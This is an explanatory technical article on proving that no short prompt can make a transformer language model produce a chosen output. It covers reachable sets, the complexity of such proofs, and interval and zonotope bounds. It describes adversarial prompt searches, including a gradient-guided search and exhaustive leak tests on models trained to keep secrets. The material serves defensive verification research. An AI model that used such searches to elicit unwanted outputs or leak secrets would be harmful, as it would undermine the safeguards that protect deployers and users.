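# Certifying that no short prompt elicits a given output: over-approximating what a transformer can produce

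## Background: language models, reachable outputs and proofs of absence

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. People who build or deploy one often want to know whether any prompt could make it produce a particular output, such as an insult or a command that deletes files on a connected computer. They usually search for such a prompt by hand or with an automatic method. If they find one, anyone can run it and see the output, but if they don't, a prompt that nobody tried may still work. To prove that no prompt in a stated set works, one needs an argument that covers the whole set at once. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to construct such arguments.

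An experiment on Falcon-7b, an open language model, illustrates why a failed search for a prompt does not prove that none exists. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took short passages of Wikipedia text and drew a target token for each, giving likely and unlikely continuations the same chance of selection. They then searched for a string of at most ten tokens that would make the target the model's most likely next token when placed in front of the passage. For strings of four tokens or more, they used greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens and uses the model's gradients to pick promising swaps. The search found a string for 46.43% of the targets. Bhargava and colleagues call the other targets unreachable, which is too strong, because a search gives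 only a lower bound on what prompts can elicit, as they acknowledge elsewhere. By their count, Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are more than 10⁴⁸ different strings of ten tokens, and any search can test only a tiny fraction of them.

A model can be prompted to produce a token even if that token's starting probability is low. Adding four or fewer tokens to the prompt made some of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

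### From tokens to logits

Reasoning about prompts that nobody has run requires reasoning about the model's computation. Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes transformers in full, and its pseudocode for the kind behind the GPT models, including training and use, takes fewer than 50 lines.

The vocabulary is a fixed list of V tokens. Many are common word fragments such as "ing" or "pre", but the list also includes single characters so that the tokens can spell any text. For each token, the model stores a vector of d numbers called its embedding. In the basic design, the model adds a second vector that depends on the token's position, because otherwise it would process the text as an unordered collection of tokens. Someone writing a prompt can therefore choose from exactly V starting vectors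 at each position, and cannot choose any vector between them.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention, the first part, moves information between positions. One matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query q. Two further matrices turn the vector at each position t in view into a key kₜ and a value vₜ. The inner product q·kₜ measures how relevant position t is, and a function called softmax converts these scores into weights:

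αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d′) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d′)

Here d′ is the length of the query and key vectors. The output is the weighted average of the values, Σₜ αₜvₜ. With three positions and scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive and sum to one, so every position in view gets some weight, and the average lies within the region that the value vectors enclose. A layer runs several such attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their results with one more matrix.

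In GPT models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A prompter therefore cannot change the vectors for fixed text that comes before their tokens, but can change those at every later position. This influence passes between positions only through attention because, as Bhargava and colleagues point out, no other component exchanges significant information between them.

The feed-forward part comes second and treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix. One simple nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. GPT-2 uses the GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. Attention and the feed-forward part each add their output to the vector they work on instead of replacing it, which is called a residual connection.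 Before each part, a normalisation step subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. RMSnorm, a version that takes less compute, doesn't subtract the mean or apply an offset.

After the last layer and a final normalisation, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The result is a list of V scores, the logits. Softmax converts them into probabilities but keeps their order, so the token with the highest logit is also the most probable. Which of two tokens ranks higher depends only on the sign of their margin, the logit of one minus the logit of the other. Under greedy decoding, the model always emits the most probable token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation to get the next. In principle, the same text therefore always leads to the same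 output, and one can treat the model as a mathematical function.

### The outputs that some prompt reaches

The prompter usually controls only part of a model's input. The rest is the fixed context, such as a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The prompter can choose any tokens for the remaining positions, and these free tokens number at most k. The reachable output set, R, contains every output that the model produces for at least one choice of free tokens. This definition comes from Bhargava and colleagues, who assume greedy decoding and set aside the trivial case in which the prompter simply types the output. In their experiments the free tokens come before the fixed context, but the definition works equally well when the fixed context comes first, as a system prompt does.

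An unwanted output is absent if it is not a member of R. Many outputs do belong to R. For passages of 8 to 32 tokens, Bhargava and colleagues found a prompt of at most ten tokens that elicited the passage's true next token in more than 97% of 5,000 cases. For the 75 tokens that Falcon-7b ranked highest, they succeeded about 89% of the time. No proof technique can certify absence where a search has found a prompt. Certificates are possible only for outputs that searches fail to reach, and a failed search does not show whether the output is unreachable or its prompt is just hard to find.

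Running more prompts does not change this, but it can quantify the uncertainty. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) draws prompts at random from a chosen distribution and derives how many draws are enough to see, with confidence 1 − δ, every category of output that occurs with probability at least p. For two categories, such as toxic and non-toxic, with p at 1% and δ at 5%, the formula gives 368 draws. The method needs no knowledge of the model's internals, so it works on models of any size. But by design it neglects outputs rarer than p, and someone searching deliberately could find such an output even if only one prompt in a billion produces it.

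### Proof by a larger set

Computing R exactly is extremely difficult for all but small networks, so verification methods compute a larger set that is easy to describe and certain to contain R. This set is called an over-approximation of R, written R⁺ here. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Johnson (2018) wanted to show that a machine controlled by a neural network never enters an unsafe state. They proved in one line, as a lemma, that if the larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, neither does the true set. For a language model, this means that an unwanted output outside R⁺ is also outside R, so no allowed prompt elicits it. But an unwanted output inside R⁺ may or may not belong to R, and R⁺ alone is not enough to determine which.

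We can compute R⁺ without running every prompt by running the network on a whole set of inputs at once. As Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, each operation takes in a set of some simple shape and returns another such set that contains every result the operation could produce from the first.

Suppose there is one unwanted token and one harmless rival. The margin is the unwanted token's logit minus the rival's, so the unwanted token can win only if the margin is above zero. Suppose the true margin ranges from −4 to −1 over all allowed prompts. A verifier that computes the range −6 to −0.5 has proved absence, because although both limits are inexact, the upper one is still below zero. A cruder verifier might return −9 to 2. This range is also correct, because it contains every true margin, but it includes positive values that no prompt produces, so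 the proof fails. Suppose instead that one of the 10⁴⁸ prompts raises the margin to 0.3. Every correct range must then extend to at least 0.3, so a correct verifier cannot prove that the token always loses to this rival, however hard that prompt would be to find.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true property, given enough time. Both verifiers in the example are sound, but the cruder one is incomplete because it raises a false alarm. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, an online introduction to this style of analysis, uses that term for cases where the computed set overlaps the forbidden zone but the true behaviours do not.

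In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and soundness concerns only the answer "holds". A sound but incomplete verifier may report a violation where none exists, because its over-approximation can include forbidden outputs that the network cannot produce. Showing that a language model can produce an output therefore still requires a prompt that elicits it.

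Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound, and so is one whose R⁺ contains the entire vocabulary. Because the free tokens allow only finitely many prompts, a verifier that ran all of them would be both sound and complete. With Falcon's vocabulary, one free token requires 65,536 runs, which is manageable, but ten free tokens require far too many. Albarghouthi makes the same point about images, which computers store in finitely many bits but which are still too numerous to try one by one. The hard part is finding a set tight enough to exclude an output somebody cares about, using a feasible amount of computation.

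Search and verification are therefore best understood as working on the same unknown set from opposite sides. If S is the set of outputs that a search has already elicited, then

S ⊆ R ⊆ R⁺

and every open case lies in R⁺ but not in S. A better search enlarges S and a tighter over-approximation shrinks R⁺. It makes sense to run both, since hours spent on tightening a bound are wasted if a prompt that elicits the output turns up in the end. What one cannot do is let a very long search stand in for the outer set. *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* has a similar complaint about certain methods that pass for formal proof but follow each run of a program only for its first steps: some errors escape them.

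### Where the question comes from

Neural network verification has older roots but became an active field only around 2017, with work on proving properties of image classifiers and neural controllers. These include properties such as that no slight change in brightness alters an image's label, or that a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) is part of this work. Bhargava and colleagues applied control theory, the engineering study of how inputs steer a system, to language models. They treated the prompt as the steering input and asked which outputs some prompt can reach, but their one proved limit on the reachable set covers a single attention layer, not a whole model.

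Neither the control-theoretic work nor the verification work on language models is mature. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) review the control-theoretic view in *When control meets large language models* as an emerging connection between two fields. Bollig (2026) remarks in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that verification issues for transformers have "only been addressed sparingly so far".

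## The exact claim and how hard it is to decide

A certificate of absence proves one exactly stated claim. Take a model, a fixed context x, a target output y and a limit k on the number of free tokens. The claim is that for every sequence u of at most k tokens, the model does not output y when it reads x with u inserted. If 𝒱 is the vocabulary, x[u] the context with u in place, and G the function from text to output, this becomes

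for all u ∈ 𝒱* with |u| ≤ k: G(x[u]) ≠ y

In other words, y lies outside the reachable output set R. The formula leaves several choices open, and some of them determine whether the claim can be true.

### Where the free tokens stand

In a chat product, the system prompt usually comes before the free tokens, and at least a marker that opens the model's turn comes after them. This fixed text does not change the form of the claim.

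The problem changes if the prompter can scatter tokens through the context instead of typing them in one block. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study how to certify that a model never leaks a secret, and they bound the number of cases for both arrangements. A block of k tokens allows about V^k prompts, however long the context is. With scattered tokens, the number of prompts also depends on the length of the context. If the prompter adds two tokens to a 100-token context, there are 5,151 ways to choose which two of the resulting 102 positions they fill, so there can be up to 5,151 times as many prompts.

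The claim must also specify which token sequences are allowed as prompts. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits any given text in one standard way, so many token sequences never arise from typing. A claim about all sequences covers these too, which makes it slightly stronger than necessary when users can only type text. If k is large enough for a prompt to contain y and a request to repeat it, the claim is probably false for any model that follows instructions, so one may want to weaken it by excluding prompts that already contain y. Feng and Stiller handle such restrictions by wrapping the model in a program that returns a known harmless output for every excluded prompt. Certifying the wrapped model for all prompts is then equivalent to certifying the original model for the allowed ones.

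### Greedy decoding or a probability threshold

Exponentials are positive, so in exact arithmetic softmax gives every token a positive probability after every prompt. A system that samples from these probabilities can produce any string, so the claim that it never produces a given target is always false. Some samplers first discard the least likely tokens, which sets their probabilities to zero, but then the claim depends on the discarding rule. The usual solutions are to assume greedy decoding or to choose a threshold τ and claim that for every u, the probability of y is at most τ.

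Under greedy decoding, a single token y is absent if for every prompt u some other token has a higher logit, and that rival can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose "yes" beats y only on half of the prompts and "no" beats it only on the other half. Then y is absent, but a verifier that tests one rival at a time across all prompts cannot prove it. Proving that the margin of y over one fixed rival is always negative is therefore sufficient but not necessary to show that y is absent. A conservative verifier counts a tie as a win for y.

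A bound on the margin also bounds the probability. Let m be the logit of y minus the logit of its rival. The softmax denominator contains the terms for both tokens and possibly others, so

p(y) ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

If m is at most −5 for every prompt, the probability of y never exceeds 0.7%. With a single rival, the margin must be below about −13.8 for that probability to be less than one in a million. If y never appears under greedy decoding, we know only that p(y) is at most one half, so the model could still emit y in nearly half of its sampled runs.

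### Strings and classes of strings

Most unwanted outputs are longer than one token. Let y consist of the tokens y₁ to yᵣ, and let the claim concern the first r tokens the model emits. Greedy decoding produces y if and only if each yᵢ has the highest logit when the input is x[u] followed by y₁ to yᵢ₋₁.

A verifier can rule out the whole string y by ruling out one of its tokens, given the earlier ones. It picks a position i, appends the tokens y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ to the text, and proves that the model does not choose yᵢ for any u. If some u did elicit y, the model would have read exactly this text at step i and chosen yᵢ, which contradicts the proof. The verifier can use whichever i has the most favourable margin. For a command that deletes files, this might be the token that names the directory.

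The converse fails because a string can be absent even when neither of its tokens can be ruled out separately. Some prompts may elicit y₁, and others may make y₂ win after y₁, while no prompt does both. If the claim uses a probability threshold, upper bounds on the r conditional probabilities can be multiplied to give an upper bound on the probability of y. For ten tokens with a bound of 0.1 each, the result is 10⁻¹⁰.

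Proving that y appears nowhere in the output is harder. The text the model writes before y depends on u, so a verifier has to follow the computation through every step or treat the model's own tokens as additional free tokens. The output also needs a length limit. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers that may write intermediate text before answering can carry out any computation that a computer can. Without a limit, deciding whether y ever appears therefore includes the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops), which no algorithm can decide in general.

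For a class of outputs, Feng and Stiller use a judge, a program that classifies each output as a leak or not. The judge might also detect translations or simple encodings of a secret, but a leak that no efficient program can detect falls outside their definition. Anyone with such a judge can also use it to filter the model's outputs, replacing every flagged one with a fixed harmless output. Feng and Stiller point out that this guarantees that no prompt elicits a leak, as long as the filter itself is trustworthy. The guarantee applies only to the filtered system, since the model itself may still produce leaks.

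### Checking every prompt

If k is very small, you can run every prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The table assumes one block of free tokens and a million runs per second. It leaves out shorter prompts, which add only about one part in 50,000 to the count.

| Free tokens | Prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,257 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 years |
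| 4 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000 years |

A million runs per second is realistic for a small model. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters and needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a million single-token runs take about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. One data-centre GPU can do about that many in a second. When the free tokens come last, each run processes only one new token, because the program can store and reuse its work on the earlier tokens. If fixed text follows the free tokens, the program must reprocess that text for every u.

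A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 56 times as much compute. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens raises the time for three free tokens to about 250 years. Hardware a thousand times faster would cut GPT-2's four years to a day and a half, but four free tokens would still take two centuries.

One pass through all the prompts settles the claim for every target. But beyond two or three free tokens, a method has to handle many prompts at once, for instance by splitting the vocabulary into groups, and this requires access to the model's internals. Feng and Stiller prove that a deterministic auditor who can only submit prompts and learn whether each one leaks must try every prompt before declaring the model safe. If one prompt is still untried, a model that leaks only on that prompt would have given the same answers as a safe model.

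They also ran complete checks on a small scale. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on invented 16-character secrets and trained them to refuse requests for the secrets. For 48 pairs of a secret and a model version, they ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed grid, using greedy decoding and one prompt at a time. At least one prompt leaked the secret in 30 pairs, and none did in the other 18. A random sample of 256 prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of the 30 leaking pairs. If only one prompt leaks, a random sample has to include 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

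Even a complete check holds only for the conditions under which it ran. When Feng and Stiller ran the same prompts in batches of eight, one of the 48 verdicts changed from safe to unsafe. Across the 48 pairs, 2,658 combinations of secret, model version and prompt leaked in at least one of the two checks, and 342 of them leaked in only one. When they again ran the prompts one at a time, in the same order, they reproduced every output. The function G in the claim must therefore describe both the model and how the computer runs it.

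### Why most long outputs are unreachable

Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one output. Prompts with at most k free tokens can therefore produce at most about V^k outputs, where V is the vocabulary size, but there are V^r strings of r tokens. If r is larger than k, at most about one in V^(r−k) of these strings is reachable. With GPT-2's vocabulary and three free tokens, this is about one in 50,000 strings of four tokens. For strings of ten tokens, the fraction is below 10⁻³².

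A similar argument works for sampling. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to at most one, so a single prompt can give a probability above τ to fewer than 1/τ strings of that length. All the prompts together can do so for at most about V^k/τ strings.

Most long outputs therefore can't be reached by any short prompt, whatever the model's weights are. But counting doesn't identify which ones, and nearly all strings of ten random tokens are gibberish that nobody would bother to exclude. People worry about fluent outputs, and reachable strings are probably far more common among these than among strings in general, because language models mostly write fluent text, even after odd prompts. For outputs of k tokens or fewer, counting excludes nothing, because there are enough prompts to reach them all.

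### Deciding the claim for transformers in general

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to answer a question grows with the size of the question. Satisfiability asks whether a given transformer accepts any input, where "accept" can mean "output y", and the size of this question is the size of the transformer's description. Emptiness is the opposite property, that the transformer accepts no input, and it corresponds to the claim of absence with no limit on k. An algorithm that decides one also decides the other.

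Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that satisfiability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every transformer in the class they consider. These transformers use hardmax attention, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. They also compute exactly, receive position numbers that grow without limit, and read inputs of any length.

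The proof relies on tiling puzzles. Each puzzle has finitely many types of tile and rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The question is whether the tiles can fill a staircase-shaped area of any size, given a prescribed first and last tile. No algorithm can answer this for every puzzle. For each puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that reads a list of tiles row by row. The first two layers work out the row and column of each tile, the third compares neighbouring tiles, and the fourth combines the results. The transformer accepts some input exactly if the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve every puzzle.

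Undecidability persists if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. Sälzer and colleagues did not know whether it extends to softmax, which real models use. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that emptiness is undecidable even for softmax transformers with two attention layers and no information about positions. By averaging over the input, these transformers can compute how often each token occurs, and they can evaluate polynomials from those frequencies. A method for deciding emptiness would therefore also decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which is known to be undecidable.

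Limiting the input length makes satisfiability decidable, since only finitely many inputs remain. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that for inputs of at most n tokens, the problem is NP-complete if n is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a witness that a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the question. The NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them. NEXPTIME allows witnesses and checks of exponential length.

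The notation for n matters because complexity theory measures difficulty relative to the length of the question. A limit of a million takes a million strokes in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so in binary the input can be exponentially longer than the question. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) explain that unary notation supplies the available space explicitly instead of only specifying its size. Unary is the appropriate choice for short prompts. Alsmann and Lange also prove the same NP-completeness for state space models, which process text with linear recurrences instead of attention, so the hardness is not peculiar to attention.

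### Fixed-width arithmetic and very long inputs

Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Satisfiability is then decidable even without a limit on input length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that it is in NEXPTIME for transformers whose positional encoding repeats with a fixed period. They show that if such a transformer accepts any input, it also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model, so a search can stop at that length.

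In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that emptiness, the problem of deciding whether a model accepts no input at all, is EXPSPACE-complete for unique-hard-attention transformers. This makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. In these transformers, each position takes information only from the position with the highest score, and ties go to the leftmost or rightmost candidate. Some transformers of size polynomial in n accept at least one input, but none shorter than 2^(2^n) tokens. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

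Bergsträßer and colleagues force inputs to be this long by making the transformer check a counter. The input consists of blocks, each containing an n-bit number and a symbol, and each block attends to the one before it to check that the number has gone up by one. An accepted input must then have 2ⁿ blocks, which form a row. The full construction puts many such rows one after another. Each block also attends to the most recent block with the same number, which holds the symbol in the same column of the previous row. These comparisons are enough to check a step-by-step record of a machine that has 2ⁿ memory cells and uses them as a much larger counter.

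The two bounds cover transformers that use word order differently, so they don't conflict, even though the result of Bergsträßer and colleagues also holds with a fixed number of bits. In the periodic class of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, every position attends to the entire input, and order matters only through the repeating code. If a token occurs twice at the same point in the period, both occurrences have the same vector in every layer. The transformer can therefore do little more than count tokens at each point in the period, and with few bits it cannot count far. This means one can cut redundant stretches out of a long input without changing the result.

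Unique hard attention can instead hide later positions with a mask and break ties in favor of the rightmost match. A position can then find the nearest earlier match at any distance, which is needed to compare rows. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME if ties go to the leftmost match.

Neither theorem exactly covers GPT models, which combine a mask, softmax attention and fixed-width numbers. Inputs of astronomical length are also irrelevant to a claim about four free tokens. NP-completeness is the result that applies to short prompts.

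### Why absence may have no short proof

A prompt that elicits y is a short proof that y is reachable, but there is no obvious short proof that no such prompt exists. Deciding whether no such prompt exists is coNP-complete, because it is the complement of an NP-complete problem. Feng and Stiller prove this for deterministic decoding and for any model and judge that can be described as a circuit or a program with a time limit.

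The proof starts from a logical formula such as (a or b) and (not a or c). It then constructs a model that reads the prompt as a list of true and false values for the variables and emits the secret exactly when those values make the formula true. Certifying that the model never emits the secret therefore means proving that no values make the formula true.

Unless NP = coNP, no certificate format gives every true claim of absence a proof of polynomial length that can be checked in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, but nobody has disproved it. A log of all V^k runs is a proof, but its length grows exponentially with k.

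This describes how the difficulty grows with k and the size of the model. If k stays fixed, V^k is polynomial in V, so a prompt with three free tokens is theoretically an easy case, even though checking all V^3 possibilities takes four years.

Feng and Stiller show that the hardness can come from the fixed context alone. They use a single transformer with fixed weights. The context contains the formula, the free tokens give the values, and the model writes out its working before it answers. Deciding whether no choice of free tokens produces the given output is still coNP-complete. Their transformer is idealised and built by hand, but a capable trained model could pose a similar problem if its system prompt contained an instruction to reveal a password only for values that satisfy a long formula.

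Sampling can make the problem harder. Finding the exact probability of a leak for even one prompt may require adding up the probabilities of a huge number of possible continuations, and Feng and Stiller show that certifying a threshold for all prompts then belongs to a class believed to be harder than coNP. A single target string doesn't require this sum, because its probability is a product of r numbers that the model computes directly, but one must still search over prompts.

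### Where the hardness begins

Feng and Stiller also look for the simplest attention models that are hard to certify. Take one attention layer with one head, followed directly by a choice between two output tokens. The margin has the form β + A/B. Here β is a constant, B is the sum of the unnormalised attention weights over all positions, and A is the sum of each weight times that position's contribution to the margin. Since B is positive,

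β + A/B > 0 exactly if A + βB > 0

The right-hand side is a sum with one term per position, so one can maximise each term separately. With GPT-2's vocabulary, four free tokens require about 200,000 evaluations instead of 6.4 × 10¹⁸, and the answer is exact.

Certification becomes coNP-complete with a second head, because the margin then contains a second fraction and its terms no longer separate. It is also coNP-complete with two attention layers of one head each. The one-head case becomes hard too if there is a third output token. The target must then beat two rivals at once, which a prompter may achieve only if a certain score falls inside a narrow interval. Proving that one fixed rival always beats the target is still easy, but deciding the actual claim is hard, because the winning rival can vary between prompts.

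*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verifying feedforward networks, which have no attention, stays in NP when numbers are rounded to a fixed number of bits and the property is linear, such as a condition on a margin. Verification is harder when the property refers to individual bits of the output. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that it is then PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

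### What the hardness results do not exclude

These theorems concern the worst case in a class of models, so they imply nothing about how hard it is to prove one claim about one trained model. The hard cases encode puzzles or formulas, and it is unclear whether an ordinary model with an ordinary system prompt resembles them.

Software can sometimes solve typical cases of an undecidable problem quickly. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a small programming language that captures some of what transformers can compute by counting. No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one input. Yet when they translated programs into a language that existing verification tools support, finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark. These programs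 describe simple patterns such as balanced brackets, so the result is weak evidence about networks with billions of weights. Verification of feedforward networks is a better precedent, because it has working tools and an annual competition despite being NP-hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues, who draw this comparison, consider transformers "largely out of reach" so far.

The theorems also concern methods that are both sound and complete. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that undecidability does not rule out incomplete methods, and that all existing verification methods for transformers are incomplete. Unless P = NP, any sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must return "unknown" for some true claims, but those may not be claims anyone cares about.

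Claims that hold by a wide margin can be much easier to prove. For one attention layer with a fixed number of heads, Feng and Stiller give an algorithm that distinguishes a largest margin of at least γ from one of at most −γ, in time polynomial in 1/γ. Their hard cases with two heads can have exponentially small margins. Adding a second layer removes much of this advantage, because their two-layer construction remains hard even when the margin shrinks only polynomially with the size of the problem.

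## Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

The hardness results do not rule out fast methods that are sound but sometimes raise false alarms. The three methods below compute an over-approximation layer by layer, and each uses a different family of shapes, called an abstract domain, to describe sets of activations. Each domain needs a rule for affine steps, which multiply by a weight matrix and add constants, and a rule for nonlinear functions such as the ReLU. Attention needs further rules because it also multiplies activations together and applies softmax.

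For image classifiers, the input set usually consists of all images that differ from a given one by at most ε in each pixel. This set is a box because each pixel value can vary within its own range independently of the others.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both range from 0 to 1. The first layer computes

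h₁ = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1
h₂ = 3x₂ + 1

and applies a ReLU to each, giving a₁ and a₂. The second layer computes two scores:

A = a₁ + 1.1a₂ − 3
B = −a₁ + a₂ + 1.2

In the original, these are the scores of two classes, but they can equally be the logits of an unwanted token A and a harmless rival B. The claim to prove is that A never wins. The margin of A over B is

m = 2a₁ + 0.1a₂ − 4.2

The margin m ranges from −4 to −0.1, with its maximum at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. The claim is therefore true, but a verifier can prove it only if its upper bound on m exceeds the true maximum by less than 0.1.

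### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each number. For an affine step y = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b, the lower limit combines positive weights with lower limits and negative weights with upper limits:

lower limit of y = Σ (wⱼ > 0) wⱼlⱼ + Σ (wⱼ < 0) wⱼuⱼ + b

For the upper limit, l and u trade places. In the example, x₂ has weight −3 in h₁, so the lower limit of h₁ uses x₂ = 1 and is −2, while the upper limit uses x₂ = 0 and is 2. The range of h₂ is 1 to 4. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of its output. This gives 0 to 2 for a₁ and leaves a₂ at 1 to 4.

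Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, handle a whole affine layer with two matrix multiplications. They describe the box by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half the width in each direction. The new box has

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. Computing limits for the entire network costs about as much as running it twice.

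In the example, the resulting ranges are −1.9 to 3.4 for A and 0.2 to 5.2 for B. Subtracting the lowest B from the highest A gives an upper limit of 3.2 on the margin, which is far too high. Gowal and colleagues recommend merging the last layer with the margin, which here means applying the interval rule directly to 2a₁ + 0.1a₂ − 4.2. This lowers the limit to 4 + 0.4 − 4.2 = 0.2, which is still above zero, so the interval method gives a false alarm.

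The remaining error arises because the limit combines a₁ = 2, which requires x₂ = 0, with a₂ = 4, which requires x₂ = 1. A box cannot record that two numbers depend on the same input. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, the interval rule treats the two terms of x − x as unrelated and returns −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. Residual connections create many such dependencies in transformers. If a layer computes −0.5x and the residual connection adds x, the sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but intervals give −1.5 to 1.5.

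Interval bounds work much better on networks trained to suit them. Gowal and colleagues added the bounds to the training objective, so that training improved the worst-case margins as well as the ordinary ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of test images that were misclassified or not proved robust fell to 8.05%, from 19.32% with the best earlier method. They used a slower, exact solver for these final proofs. The result is encouraging for anyone willing to train a model with verification in mind, but it does not help with a language model that already exists.

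### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes every number in the network as a centre plus multiples of error terms ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1:

x = c₀ + c₁ε₁ + c₂ε₂ + …

Different numbers can share error terms, which lets the domain represent how they vary together. If x ranges from −1 to 1, then x = ε₁, and x − x = ε₁ − ε₁ = 0. Each number ranges over c₀ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its other coefficients.

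Affine steps lose nothing. One applies the weight matrix to the centre and to the coefficients of each error term, and adds the constants to the centre. In the example, the inputs are x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, which gives

h₁ = 0.5ε₁ − 1.5ε₂
h₂ = 2.5 + 1.5ε₂

The ranges are the same as before, but both expressions now contain ε₂.

The ReLU is exact when its input cannot change sign. It copies an input that is never negative, and it returns zero for one that is never positive. An input that can have either sign makes the ReLU unstable, and no zonotope fits its bent graph exactly. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced the rule used in their verifier DeepZ:

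y = λx + μ + με_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

The rule is sound because the difference between ReLU(x) and λx is 0 at x = 0 and rises in a straight line to 2μ at each end of the range, so it always lies between 0 and 2μ. The new error term covers this difference. Other slopes also give sound rules with a suitable error term. Singh and colleagues chose this one because it minimises the area of the parallelogram that encloses the graph. It is a sensible default but not always the best choice for a particular margin.

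For x between −1 and 1, the slope is 0.5 and the result is 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25, which ranges from −0.5 to 1. This is wider than the interval answer, 0 to 1, and includes negative values that a ReLU cannot produce. But the zonotope still records how the result depends on x. If a later layer subtracts 0.5x, the zonotope gives the exact range, 0 to 0.5, while intervals give −0.5 to 1.5.

In the two-layer network, h₁ runs from −2 to 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5 and

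a₁ = 0.5 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.75ε₂ + 0.5ε₃

The second ReLU copies h₂. Substituting both into the margin gives

m = −2.95 + 0.5ε₁ − 1.35ε₂ + ε₃

The absolute values of the error terms' coefficients add up to 2.85, so m is at most −0.1. The zonotope proves the claim, and its upper limit is exact. The two effects of x₂ now partly cancel, because x₂ contributes −1.5ε₂ through a₁ and +0.15ε₂ through a₂.

Anderson and colleagues present this network as an example where a single zonotope fails. They use an older ReLU rule, which cuts the zonotope where h₁ changes sign, processes the two parts separately, and encloses both results in one new zonotope. This new zonotope is loose enough to include a point where A and B tie.

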